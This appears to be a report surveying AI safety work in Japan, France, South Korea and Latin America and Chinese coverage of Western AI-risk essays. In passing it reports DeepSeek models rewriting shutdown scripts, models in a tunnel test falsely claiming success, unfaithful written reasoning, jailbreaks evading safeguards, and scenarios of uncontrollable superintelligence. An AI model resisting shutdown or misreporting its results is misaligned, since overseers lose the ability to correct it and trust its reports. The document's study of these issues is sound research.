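Some of Japan's most concrete technical work evaluates whether models' answers are safe. *慎重な安全性評価* ("Careful safety evaluation"), by Tetsuro Takahashi (2025), describes a large experiment in which people rated the answers of Japanese models from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that an answer was safe and very useful, a 3 that it was safe but evasive or mistaken, and a 1 that it gave out information the model should have withheld. The researchers then compared models by their shares of acceptable and harmful answers.

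Human raters are slow, so developers would like a program to do the job. Sekine (2025), a deputy director of J-AISI, compared two kinds. One kind is a general language model that has instructions to act as a judge. The other is a "guardrail" model, which its developers have trained specifically to detect unsafe content. Sekine measured them with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged answers that are really unsafe) and recall *R* (the share of unsafe answers that the program flags):

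F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, suppose there are 100 unsafe answers, and a program flags 50 answers, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4, and its F1 score is 0.53. A perfect program would score 1.

| Program | Type | AnswerCarefully | WildGuardTestJP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | general model | 0.812 | 0.614 |
| gpt-oss-20b | general model | 0.799 | 0.808 |
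| GPT-4 | general model | 0.803 | not given |
| WildGuard | guardrail | 0.499 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | guardrail | 0.638 | 0.901 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | guardrail | 0.755 | 0.875 |

All three guardrail models did worse than both general models on AnswerCarefully, a set of questions that Japanese researchers wrote for Japanese users. On WildGuardTestJP, a Japanese translation of an English test set, two of the guardrail models beat both general models. Sekine was still analyzing why the results differed. One possibility is that guardrail models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from English examples, which are more like the translated test than like AnswerCarefully. If so, a developer who relied on the translated test would overestimate how well a guardrail protects people in Japan.

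This is useful work on content safety, but it wouldn't reveal whether an agent resists being shut down.

### Living with AI that people can't control

Japan's most distinctive contribution to the alignment debate is a proposal for what to do if people fail to control AI. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of ALIGN, set it out in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024). The "singularity" is the point at which AI far surpasses people and begins to dominate events. JSAI published a version by Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (2024).

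Yamakawa argues that superintelligence will probably arrive, because the technology is advancing and stopping its development would be very difficult. A superintelligence that lasts will probably work to preserve itself, and it may put human interests second. Nobody has a reliable way to control such a system. He therefore argues that some researchers should study how people could survive, and keep as many of their values as possible, in a world they no longer control. If someone finds a way to keep control, the only loss will be the cost of the research.

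The proposal has three parts. Researchers would study how superintelligences might behave, for example by simulating societies of AI agents to see which values develop. They would look for ways to influence these systems, such as by encouraging concern for all intelligent life. They would also help people adapt through decentralized institutions and new forms of education. One question Yamakawa suggests is at what stage a superintelligence would no longer need people.

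Most researchers who work on control would respond to a model like DeepSeek's, which rewrote shutdown scripts in Concordia's tests, by trying to fix it so that it stayed under human control. Yamakawa would also ask what could keep people safe if nobody could fix it. Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes one answer, an "AI immune system" in which other AI systems watch for rogue ones and restrain them. Yamakawa also proposes a treaty between people and AI systems for their joint defense, and a gradual transition from human-led to AI-led government that few people who work on control would accept.

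Yamakawa turned the idea into a public campaign in June 2025 with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025). The manifesto says that in the most promising future, people and AIs flourish together and protect each other's well-being. It appeals to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions. Yamakawa reports in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that more than 170 people had signed by the first public discussion, though others were hesitant. The campaign became a section of ALIGN in January 2026, as Yamakawa announced in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026).

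When the manifesto appeared on LessWrong, one reader immediately objected that symbiosis with a superintelligence would itself require alignment. A system that doesn't care about people and can't be stopped has no reason to keep a treaty with them. Another reader replied that the manifesto doesn't oppose work on control, and that a superintelligence might be neither fully aligned nor fully hostile, in which case preparation could make the outcome tolerable rather than bad.

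The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the proposal a lot. An AI immune system would protect people only if the AIs policing the others were on people's side, so alignment would already have to have succeeded at least partly. When someone asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa pointed to the robustness that biological societies have developed over a long time. But a superintelligence could learn about that robustness from written records and then no longer need living people.

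Some of Yamakawa's colleagues are trying to make the idea more precise. One ALIGN project sought the conditions under which a system of people, ordinary AI and superintelligence would be stable. It models the participants as a group that builds shared beliefs, and calculates how well those beliefs fit the world. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) applies the same theory to present-day problems such as political polarization. It argues that training each model to obey can't solve problems that arise when many people and models interact. This approach is a better starting point for research than a treaty with a superintelligence, because researchers can test it on existing systems.

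### The case for more money

Koskinen spent about 120 hours studying the finances of Japanese safety groups and concluded that they needed another $2.1 million. Koskinen thinks this would let them hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. Koskinen discloses running one of the groups that would benefit.

A mid-career researcher in Japan costs about $60,000 a year including taxes and insurance, by Koskinen's estimate, compared with at least $105,000 for an entry-level researcher in the United States. At that price, 45 people would cost $2.7 million, so the plan presumably depends on other income or on some people starting partway through the year. The saving may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the Japanese figure is based on an average salary and a good machine-learning engineer in Tokyo could probably earn more.

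There is stronger evidence that money is short. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only small requests for event venues succeeded. J-AISI has no grant program, and Koskinen doubts it could fund nonprofits. Meanwhile, volunteers put on about 80 events in a year.

No one has published a reliable count of Japan's alignment researchers. Koskinen has talked with about a third of the community and knows about a dozen people who came from overseas, did independent research for around six months, found no funding and left the field. Koskinen estimates that the real number who left this way is two to four times as high, or roughly 25 to 50 people, which would be about as many researchers as Koskinen now wants to hire.

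Ajay replies in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* that money won't help until Japan decides what to specialize in. Ajay is an engineer at a Tokyo company that is building a test environment for frontier models under a government contract. Ajay argues that Singapore gave talented people a reason to go there by choosing to specialize in verifying AI systems. This may be good advice for J-AISI, which has money and a very broad mission, but it is less helpful to a volunteer group that can't pay its first employee.

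### Unpersuasive arguments or too few jobs

In an online discussion, a lawyer who helped found AI Safety Tokyo argued that abstract arguments about AI risk will never catch on in Japan. The usual argument starts from general premises and ends with a small chance of a very specific catastrophe. The lawyer would start with the high chance that AI will disrupt society and ask what people need to find out. Another participant recalled that nobody they had talked to over a weekend had developed or run safety-critical systems, such as those in aviation or nuclear energy, and thought that practical arguments should do well in such a cautious country.

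Japan has many people who might respond to practical arguments. JST CRDS's *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), a survey by a government research agency, describes two groups that engineers and researchers founded in April 2018 to improve the quality of machine-learning systems. Their field has since produced detailed guidelines for products such as self-driving cars, and Japan leads 17 of the 67 projects in the main international committee on AI standards. The survey includes superintelligence and harmful sub-goals among AI risks, but only in a single line of a long table. The public also seems open to the subject. In Tanibe's *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (2026), a survey of public attitudes to AI risk, most people expected more good than harm from AI, but their most common worry was unforeseen risks.

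The shortage of jobs better explains why people leave. The people in Koskinen's account already accepted the arguments, and some had completed selective training programs. But most of them came from abroad, so their departure doesn't explain why so few Japanese researchers joined.

Japan also has paid jobs in other kinds of AI safety. RIKEN has an AI Safety and Reliability Unit, listed in the program of RIKEN AIP's *FY2025 AIP Symposium* (2026). J-AISI (2025) lists projects at national institutes on fact-checking and building safety datasets. According to LY Corporation's *Trustworthy AI*, researchers at the company, which runs the messaging app Line, published a paper in August 2026 on how a method for making models' answers safer can be gamed. That subject is close to alignment, but a count of Japan's alignment groups would not include these researchers.

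The two explanations are connected because Japanese institutions pay for safety work when they see the problem as their own, and so far they have seen unreliable products and harmful content that way more readily than loss of control. A funder could find out which obstacle matters more by advertising ten alignment jobs in Japanese, half described as research on superintelligence and half as research on preventing AI agents from failing in unexpected ways. If few Japanese researchers applied for either kind, a lack of money would not be the main problem.

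## France, South Korea and Latin America: three smaller research communities

France has a state institute for AI safety, a small nonprofit that does much of its teaching in French, and older research groups that try to prove software reliable. South Korea also has a state institute, and a law that covers the most powerful models. In Latin America, students and volunteers run many of the safety groups, some of which began with foreign help. Nobody has published a reliable count of safety researchers in any of the three, so the evidence comes from individual organizations and papers.

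### A nonprofit in Paris

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) began work in Paris in March 2024. Within a year it had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers. Its staff teach a for-credit course on the safety of general-purpose AI at two of France's top universities. The lectures are on YouTube in French, so French speakers can learn the basics without reading English forum posts.

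CeSIA also worked with nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos got more than 3 million views in a month. In its talks, CeSIA shows failures that researchers have already observed and avoids theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This approach fits the view of the lawyer in Tokyo who thought abstract arguments would never catch on.

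Its main technical project is BELLS, a benchmark for safeguards, the programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs for signs of trouble. The team tested safeguards on several sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Every safeguard detected less than 34.2 percent of the jailbreaks in at least one set. A company that had tested its safeguard only on the other sets would have missed this weakness. Sekine found a similar problem with guardrail models in Japan.

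Most of CeSIA's money has come from private foundations, several of them outside France, such as Effektiv Spenden in Germany. The European Union's Erasmus+ program paid for some of its training camps. But donations are hard to find. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, sought at least $150,000 and had raised nothing nine days before it closed in January 2026. The team has not grown much. Segerie (2026), CeSIA's director, mentions a team of seven, though this may exclude freelancers.

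Diplomacy now takes up much of CeSIA's effort. The group started the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, a call for international limits on the most dangerous uses and abilities of AI. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. In July 2026, according to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, the group joined six other European organizations in urging the European Commission to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which allow fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* sets a goal of building, over the next 18 months, the capacity to replace companies' voluntary promises with binding ones.

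Focusing on policy may be the best use of CeSIA's seven people, but a count of French alignment papers would therefore miss most of what it does. The three jobs it advertised in spring 2026 were in communications, policy analysis and operations.

### INESIA and the replica road tunnel

The French government launched its state institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA), on January 31, 2025, ten days before world leaders met in Paris for a summit on AI. *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, an earlier note from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, warned that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, and called for an evaluation center in 2024.

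INESIA is a joint program of four public bodies and is not itself a legal entity. Its members are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science institute; PEReN, a government unit that studies digital platforms; and LNE, the national testing laboratory. China's AI Safety and Development Association is also a network of existing organizations, but INESIA's members had a lot of relevant testing experience. LNE (2025) says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

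Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) explains that INESIA differs from most other AI safety institutes because it supports the European Union's AI Act. It therefore deals with every kind of system the act regulates, including ones that are neither generative nor advanced, such as a program that sorts job applications. Inria also planned a ranking of models in French, partly based on questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. This ranking would measure the models' capability in French, not their safety.

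On December 7, 2026, INESIA presented its work on national security. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cybersecurity, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the manipulation of information. Loss of control is not one of them, although research on agents could help address it. For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its test methods, follow up on AI incidents and work more closely with institutes abroad.

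ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on cybersecurity the same day. Boero (2026) reports in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* that the tests included flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and a replica of a road tunnel in which AI models took control of the fans. The models did some impressive work, but they also reported successes that had not happened. Testers who relied on a model's own account would therefore overestimate what it can do, so someone has to check its reports, for example by confirming that the fans have stopped.

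False reports of this kind also matter for alignment. The operator of a real tunnel who asks an agent to restart the ventilation needs to know whether it worked, and an agent that falsely reports success can cause an accident even without a malicious user.

France is also spending more on research. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria is starting a 13.5 million euro program to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. France's main AI research program has 73 million euros over six years, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle, un grand programme de recherche* (2024), so the new program's budget is a little under a fifth of that. Some of the larger program's money also goes to work on trustworthy AI, so the share of public money that supports safety depends on whether one counts that work.

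France may be interested in safety partly because it has little chance of leading in models. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building them, and as trying to gain influence through its expertise in testing.

French has two words for safety and security, but people don't use them consistently. CeSIA notes that "safety" usually becomes *sécurité* and "security" becomes *sûreté*, but Institut Montaigne calls the foreign AI safety institutes *instituts de sûreté*, and French nuclear engineers also use *sûreté* for safety. In ANSSI's name, *sécurité* means protection against hackers. Like *anquan* in Chinese, *sécurité* is therefore ambiguous, and a search for *sécurité de l'IA* will find both CeSIA's warnings about loss of control and advice on protecting a company's servers.

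### Proving that a neural network is safe

Some of France's most rigorous safety research belongs to an older tradition of proving that the software in aircraft, trains and power stations can't fail in certain ways. CEA-List, a public research institute near Paris, has extended these methods to neural networks. According to its *Scientific report 2025* (2025), the institute's program PyRAT won an "AI Safety Challenge" run by the French Defense Ministry's AI agency.

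PyRAT calculates what a network could do for a whole range of inputs at once. Take a single artificial neuron that computes

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

and suppose that the input *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The output must then lie between 0 and 0.2. If the system is dangerous only when *y* exceeds 0.5, this short calculation proves it safe for infinitely many inputs, which no number of individual tests could do.

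The method works best on small networks with a narrow task, such as detecting obstacles. In a network with billions of parameters, the calculated ranges tend to become so wide that they prove nothing. Engineers must also be able to define "safe" as a condition on the output, which is easy for a braking system but not for a chatbot that might deceive someone. CEA-List's researchers are doing safety research, but few people in the alignment community would consider it part of their field.

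FinAI-Lab, a group at the French engineering school Télécom Paris, gave legal advice on an Inria paper about AI agents, and G7 ministers then cited the paper in a declaration (FinAI-Lab, 2026). The paper makes nine recommendations for decision-makers (Inria, 2026).

### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, the best-known skeptic about AI risk, is French. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work on neural networks. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous."

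LeCun thinks that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world and that making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. Since nobody knows how to build a system that has it, he argues, nobody can work out how to make one safe, just as engineers could not have made jet engines safe before inventing them. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people want power because they evolved as a social species, and a machine would have no such history.

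LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an alternative design. The system would predict the results of its possible actions, give each result a penalty and choose the action with the lowest total. Engineers would permanently build in some of the penalties. For a household robot, the fastest way to bring coffee might be to push past a child, but the fixed penalty for hurting someone would outweigh the time saved.

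The argument about domination doesn't answer the worry about instrumental convergence. The DeepSeek models that disabled shutdown software were probably trying to finish their tasks, not to gain power. LeCun's design would work only if engineers could write objectives that covered situations they had not foreseen, which is a large part of the alignment problem. He expects them to solve this by trial and error, as they did with aircraft. His disagreement with alignment researchers is therefore mostly about how hard and how urgent the problem is.

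His argument about timing also doesn't apply to misuse. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a spring 2026 newsletter, mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. A criminal could do great harm with such a model even if it understood the physical world less well than a cat.

LeCun's view is not necessarily typical of French AI researchers. He has spent most of his career in the United States and argues mainly in English, although the company he founded after leaving Meta is headquartered in Paris. There is no good survey of how many French AI researchers agree with him.

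The French public seems much more worried. In an OpinionWay poll for CeSIA, cited in the newsletter, 75 percent said they feared losing control of some AI systems. Only 8 percent wanted France and Europe to develop AI faster, 42 percent wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it for a time, and the remaining half chose neither. CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of questions may have influenced the results, but support for faster development is so low that better wording would probably not produce a majority for it.

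### What happened to safety at the Paris summit

In February 2025, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park as the AI Safety Summit, and named it the AI Action Summit. Inria lists its five themes as the future of work, innovation, governance, AI for the common good, and trust. Safety came mostly under trust. Campus France, a government agency, announced about a hundred side events for February 11, on topics such as democracy, the environment, manipulation of information and cybersecurity.

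The summit's clearest results on safety were about cybersecurity. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) analyzes the risks that attackers pose to AI systems. According to ANSSI, 19 international partners signed the English version. The agency also ran a crisis exercise, described in its *AI & Cyber* (2025). Both were useful, but they focused more on securing AI systems against attack than on preventing harm from the systems themselves. The summit also let AI safety institutes from several countries compare test methods.

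About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's final declaration, which called for AI to be safe but set no limits on dangerous systems. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain wanted more on national security, while Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. CeSIA complains that the summit made no significant progress on international coordination about risks, and quotes President Emmanuel Macron's promise there that France would "accelerate."

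CeSIA had hoped for more, so it is not a neutral judge. But Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for publishing safety thresholds and faced no penalty, which partly supports the criticism.

French policy has focused more on safety since then. As G7 chair in 2026, France made an international consensus on AI safety one of its aims for the group's digital policy work. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and company representatives to a meeting on the subject at the presidential palace on November 9.

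### What South Korean law requires

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, six months after hosting the second summit in the series. The institute is part of a large public laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and started with plans for about 30 staff. Its Korean name uses *anjeon* (안전), the Korean reading of the characters that Chinese speakers pronounce *anquan*. But Koreans normally use another word, *boan* (보안), for computer security, so Korean writers can make the distinction that Zhao would like Chinese writers to make.

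The AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It gives the institute a legal basis and sets three main kinds of duty for companies. They must tell people when they are using generative AI and label its output. They must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine, hiring and lending. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling accidents.

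The duties for powerful models start at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a model at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of words and word fragments in its training text. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time and learns from 10 trillion fragments needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or less than a fiftieth of the threshold. Korean companies could build many useful models without coming near it, so this part of the law is aimed mainly at the largest foreign developers.

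The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, the effect on its reputation would matter far more than the fine. The act also has no list of banned uses, unlike the European AI Act.

### What South Korean researchers study

These rules don't prescribe research topics, and some of the most relevant Korean work has little to do with them. At KAIST, a leading technical university, Dongyoon Hahm, Kimin Lee and colleagues trained language models to act as agents on ordinary tasks, such as finding information on websites. The training data contained nothing harmful, but afterward the models were more likely to carry out harmful requests and less likely to refuse them.

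As a remedy, the team inserted a short, automatically chosen text at the start of each response, which steered the model toward refusing harmful tasks but left it able to do harmless ones. Their result fits the finding from Peking University that later training easily undoes alignment. It also suggests that a company could make its model less safe without noticing, since a developer who adds web browsing has no obvious reason to repeat the old refusal tests. Korean law would require a new risk assessment only for the very largest models and for high-impact uses.

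MobileSafetyBench, an earlier benchmark from Lee's group, tested agents that operate a smartphone. An agent might have to decide whether to forward a private message, or might receive a text message containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The KAIST researchers wrote both papers in English, but the law, official guidance and most public debate are in Korean. Readers who don't know Korean can therefore follow the research well but learn much less about how companies apply the rules.

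Two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Naver soon published a framework that covers both misuse and loss of control, and said it would evaluate its most advanced models every three months. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, has released free guardrail models that detect harmful content and attacks in Korean. Kakao's models mainly address content safety, while Naver's framework is a stated policy on frontier risks. Neither shows how many people at Kakao or Naver work on alignment.

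Korean safety researchers depend less on donors than CeSIA does. The state pays for the institute and much university research, and companies pay for their own teams. This gives researchers regular jobs, but it probably favors subjects that a ministry or product manager already considers important. An independent Korean group that wanted to study more speculative risks would have the same trouble finding money as the volunteers in Tokyo.

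### Training camps and student groups in Latin America

No Latin American country was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Much of the region's alignment community grew out of short courses and student groups, some of which began with help from Europe.

CeSIA's founders created ML4Good, a ten-day camp that teaches technical AI safety to people who can already program. They held a camp in Brazil in July 2024 with the Condor Initiative, which works with talented Latin American students. CeSIA says the camp started or revived four local groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil, including one at the University of São Paulo. When asked whether they would recommend ML4Good camps, participants consistently give a score above nine out of ten.

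These results are promising but hard to evaluate. The rating shows only that people enjoyed the camp, and a new group may be small and short-lived. According to Segerie, organizers had held more than 20 ML4Good camps worldwide by 2026. If each had 20 participants, more than 400 people would have attended. There is no reliable figure for how many of the Latin Americans among them now work on AI safety, or in which countries.

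Buenos Aires has one of the most active communities. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, a student group at the University of Buenos Aires, runs courses and reading groups. Iván Arcuschin, a researcher at the university, led a widely read 2025 paper on whether models actually use the reasoning they write out. The team asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13 percent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 0.04 percent when allowed to reason at length.

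The paper is directly relevant to alignment because a developer who reads a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions needs that reasoning to be honest. But it is in English, and several of the co-authors work at Google DeepMind in London. It shows that a researcher in Argentina can do leading alignment work through international programs, but not that Argentina has many paid jobs in the field.

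Brazil has also produced alignment research. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa wrote a doctoral thesis on value alignment at a Catholic university in Porto Alegre and the University of Bonn, and continued to work in Germany. Careers like this help the field, but they leave fewer experienced people in Brazil to supervise students.

Most research in Spanish and Portuguese is closer to policy, bias and content safety than to alignment. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a nonprofit with staff in several Spanish-speaking countries, writes in Spanish about AI regulation and other global dangers. In Mexico, researchers at the National Autonomous University helped run a competition for programs that detect hate speech against LGBT people in Mexican Spanish. A search for alignment papers would not find any of this work, although the competition concerns a harm that filters trained on English could easily miss.

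Luciana Benotti and colleagues at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina worked with 370 teachers and more than 5,000 students at Latin American schools to build a set of 46,499 sentences for testing language models for stereotypes. Teachers and students know which insults and assumptions are common in their towns. A research team in California would be unlikely to think of many of these, and translating an American test would not reveal them.

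### Who writes about AI bias

In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) found very few authors from poorer countries in research on AI bias, although one might expect more of them there than in other parts of AI safety, since bias already harms people in those countries. They collected 692 papers, nearly all published since 2015, and recorded the country of each first author's institution. The United States accounted for 48.7 percent. South Asia, Africa and Latin America were all substantially underrepresented.

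Hung's figures for AI research as a whole give some idea of what to expect if bias researchers were spread evenly through the field.

| Country | Bias papers by first author, 2015–2026 (%) | All AI papers, 2015 (%) | All AI papers, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.7 | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| China | 7.4 | 17.0 | 35.9 |
| United Kingdom | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| India | 2.9 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

The American share of bias papers is three to four times the American share of AI papers. India's share of bias papers is about a third of its share of AI papers, even though many Indian researchers work in English. The two counts divide credit differently, but this can't explain gaps of that size.

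The imbalance is greatest in general work on fairness, where 58.3 percent of first authors are at American institutions. Shrestha and colleagues consider this the most important area because researchers in medicine, recommender systems and other fields take their definitions and tests from it. Much of the early debate was about a program that overestimated the risk that Black defendants in the United States would reoffend, relative to white defendants. A test built around those two groups would be of limited use in Peru, where discrimination often depends on whether someone speaks Quechua.

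The true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Shrestha and colleagues used English search terms and searched mainly English-language databases, which leave out many regional journals. They would probably have missed, for example, a Brazilian article on racial bias in facial recognition written in Portuguese for a law journal. They expect wider coverage to reduce the imbalance but not reverse it.

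Studies of public debate have the same gap. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI risks the media emphasize in 27 countries, but it used only articles in English, and its six regions do not include South America. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content and cognitive risks, but this ranking is not evidence of which risks newspapers in Bogotá or São Paulo emphasize.

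Latin Americans are scarce in both alignment and bias research, which suggests that money, supervisors and access to international journals matter more than skepticism about loss of control. If skepticism were the main reason for the shortage of alignment research, Latin Americans should be much better represented in research on bias.

### Three ways into the field

A state institute offers the most secure jobs. INESIA's researchers already work for public bodies, and they can test a model on a replica of a road tunnel, which no student group could afford. But the government chooses the research subjects. INESIA currently works mostly on national security, so a young researcher who wants to study deception in AI models may have to present it as a cybersecurity problem. A state institute also needs people trained elsewhere, as Japan's did when it set out to triple its staff.

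University groups such as Lee's at KAIST train those people. Students get a degree, a supervisor and publications that other employers recognize, and they can choose questions that no ministry has asked. The work also continues when public interest fades, because professors have permanent jobs. But this route depends on a professor who is already interested. CeSIA's course in Paris partly solves this problem by bringing outside teachers into a university, where students can earn credit for the course.

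Volunteer programs can start almost anywhere, because a ten-day camp needs only a few teachers, a building and a modest grant. The camp in Brazil reached students whose universities may have had nobody working on alignment. A camp can teach someone enough to begin, but it doesn't provide a salary for the years it takes to become a good researcher. Without paid work nearby, the most successful graduates will probably move abroad or change fields, as many did in Japan.

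A few university positions would probably help Latin America more than another round of camps. The camps have already found interested students, and Arcuschin's work shows that good research is possible in Buenos Aires. If organizers asked every camp graduate two years later where they worked and on what, donors could see whether a shortage of jobs keeps them from continuing in safety research.

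## Translation between English and Chinese writing on AI risk

Chinese media often summarize major English essays on AI risk within a day or two of publication. The summaries usually cover the technical forecasts, but many leave out passages about the rivalry between China and the United States. English-language readers depend on a few newsletters and translation projects to learn what Chinese experts and officials write.

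### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

The most detailed evidence comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), which the online magazine AI Frontiers published in May. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who reads Chinese, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Duff picked four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years and collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss them, including news articles, posts on the messaging app WeChat and threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

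| Essay | Subject | Chinese sources | Likely readers in China | Sources that mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | Keeping the US ahead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | hundreds of thousands | not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | How states may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | hundreds of thousands | not given |
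| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and others) | A race between the US and China to superintelligence | over 20 | over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and defenses against them | over 20 | over 1 million | 18% |

AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarized Amodei's essay the day after it came out, and Duff considers the summary faithful. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he wants to keep advanced chips from China and the essay presents the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. News stories reach China almost as quickly. On September 8, 2026, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By the morning of September 10, a Chinese state news site had posted a Global Times article about the Axios report. *2026: US, PRC Press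 on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates that article into English. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reported that the warnings had drawn attention in China.

An earlier study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, searched news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and looked closely at nine items, most of them from the first few days after the forecast's release in April 2025. Several posts appeared within a day but contained some mistakes. More than one described the 71-page forecast as 76 pages long, which suggests that the writers copied from each other. If copying is common, Duff's 61 sources represent far fewer than 61 independent readings of the originals.

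### What the summaries left out

Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources in Duff's study mention it, usually in passing. For the two essays without a separate figure, the share works out at about half.

Some of the changes were small. A Chinese recruitment firm translated Amodei's essay and replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The financial news service Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation that kept Amodei's general warning about authoritarian governments misusing AI but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. AI Era cut more from "AI 2027", publishing a timeline that included every major technical step but left out everything about China.

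Leaving out the race also removes part of the safety argument. In "AI 2027", the United States and China both cut corners on safety because each fears losing. Readers of only AI Era's timeline learn that an AI system is consolidating power by December 2027, but not why nobody slowed down when there were signs of trouble.

A user of Bilibili, a Chinese site similar to YouTube, may also have cut alignment from a three-hour interview with two of the forecast's authors. The user uploaded 46 minutes of it with subtitles, stopping before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* treats this as an editorial choice, but the user uploaded the first four sections in order and may simply have lost interest in subtitling the rest.

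Writers and editors probably made most of the cuts themselves. China's censors left the originals of all four essays accessible, and some Chinese writers discussed the rivalry openly. One blogger on Juejin, a site for programmers, covered the race, the theft of AI models and even Taiwan in a post whose title called the forecast science fiction. The post had 24 views about two weeks later.

The way censorship works encourages writers to be cautious. According to the Carnegie Endowment, software checks online content first and people decide the ambiguous cases, so writers can't be sure in advance what will pass. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek programmer whose post about AI and jobs went viral, cut short a passage on a communist future, remarking that it might not clear the censors. The post stayed online and a state-owned newspaper covered it, so Liu may have been more careful than necessary. Duff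 adds that many readers of technology news may find new models more interesting than geopolitics.

### What the study can't show

About 85 percent of Duff's sources took no position on the essays. Duff describes the coverage as "serious, sympathetic engagement", but a neutral summary shows only that its writer expected people to read it. The study is good evidence of awareness among Chinese people who follow technology news, but much weaker evidence of what they believe.

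This evidence doesn't show whether any researcher changed their mind. Duff suggests that writers for outlets such as AI Era may influence officials and employees at AI companies, and cites research by Matt Sheehan on how Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign ideas into regulation. This is plausible, but nobody has traced a decision at a Chinese company or ministry to one of these essays. To measure an effect on researchers, someone would have to ask the same people about their views before and after reading the essays.

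The sample also excludes people who had never heard of the essays, because every source is about at least one of them. A million readers is a large audience for an essay on AI, but small compared with China's more than one billion internet users. The count may include people who opened an article but read only the headline.

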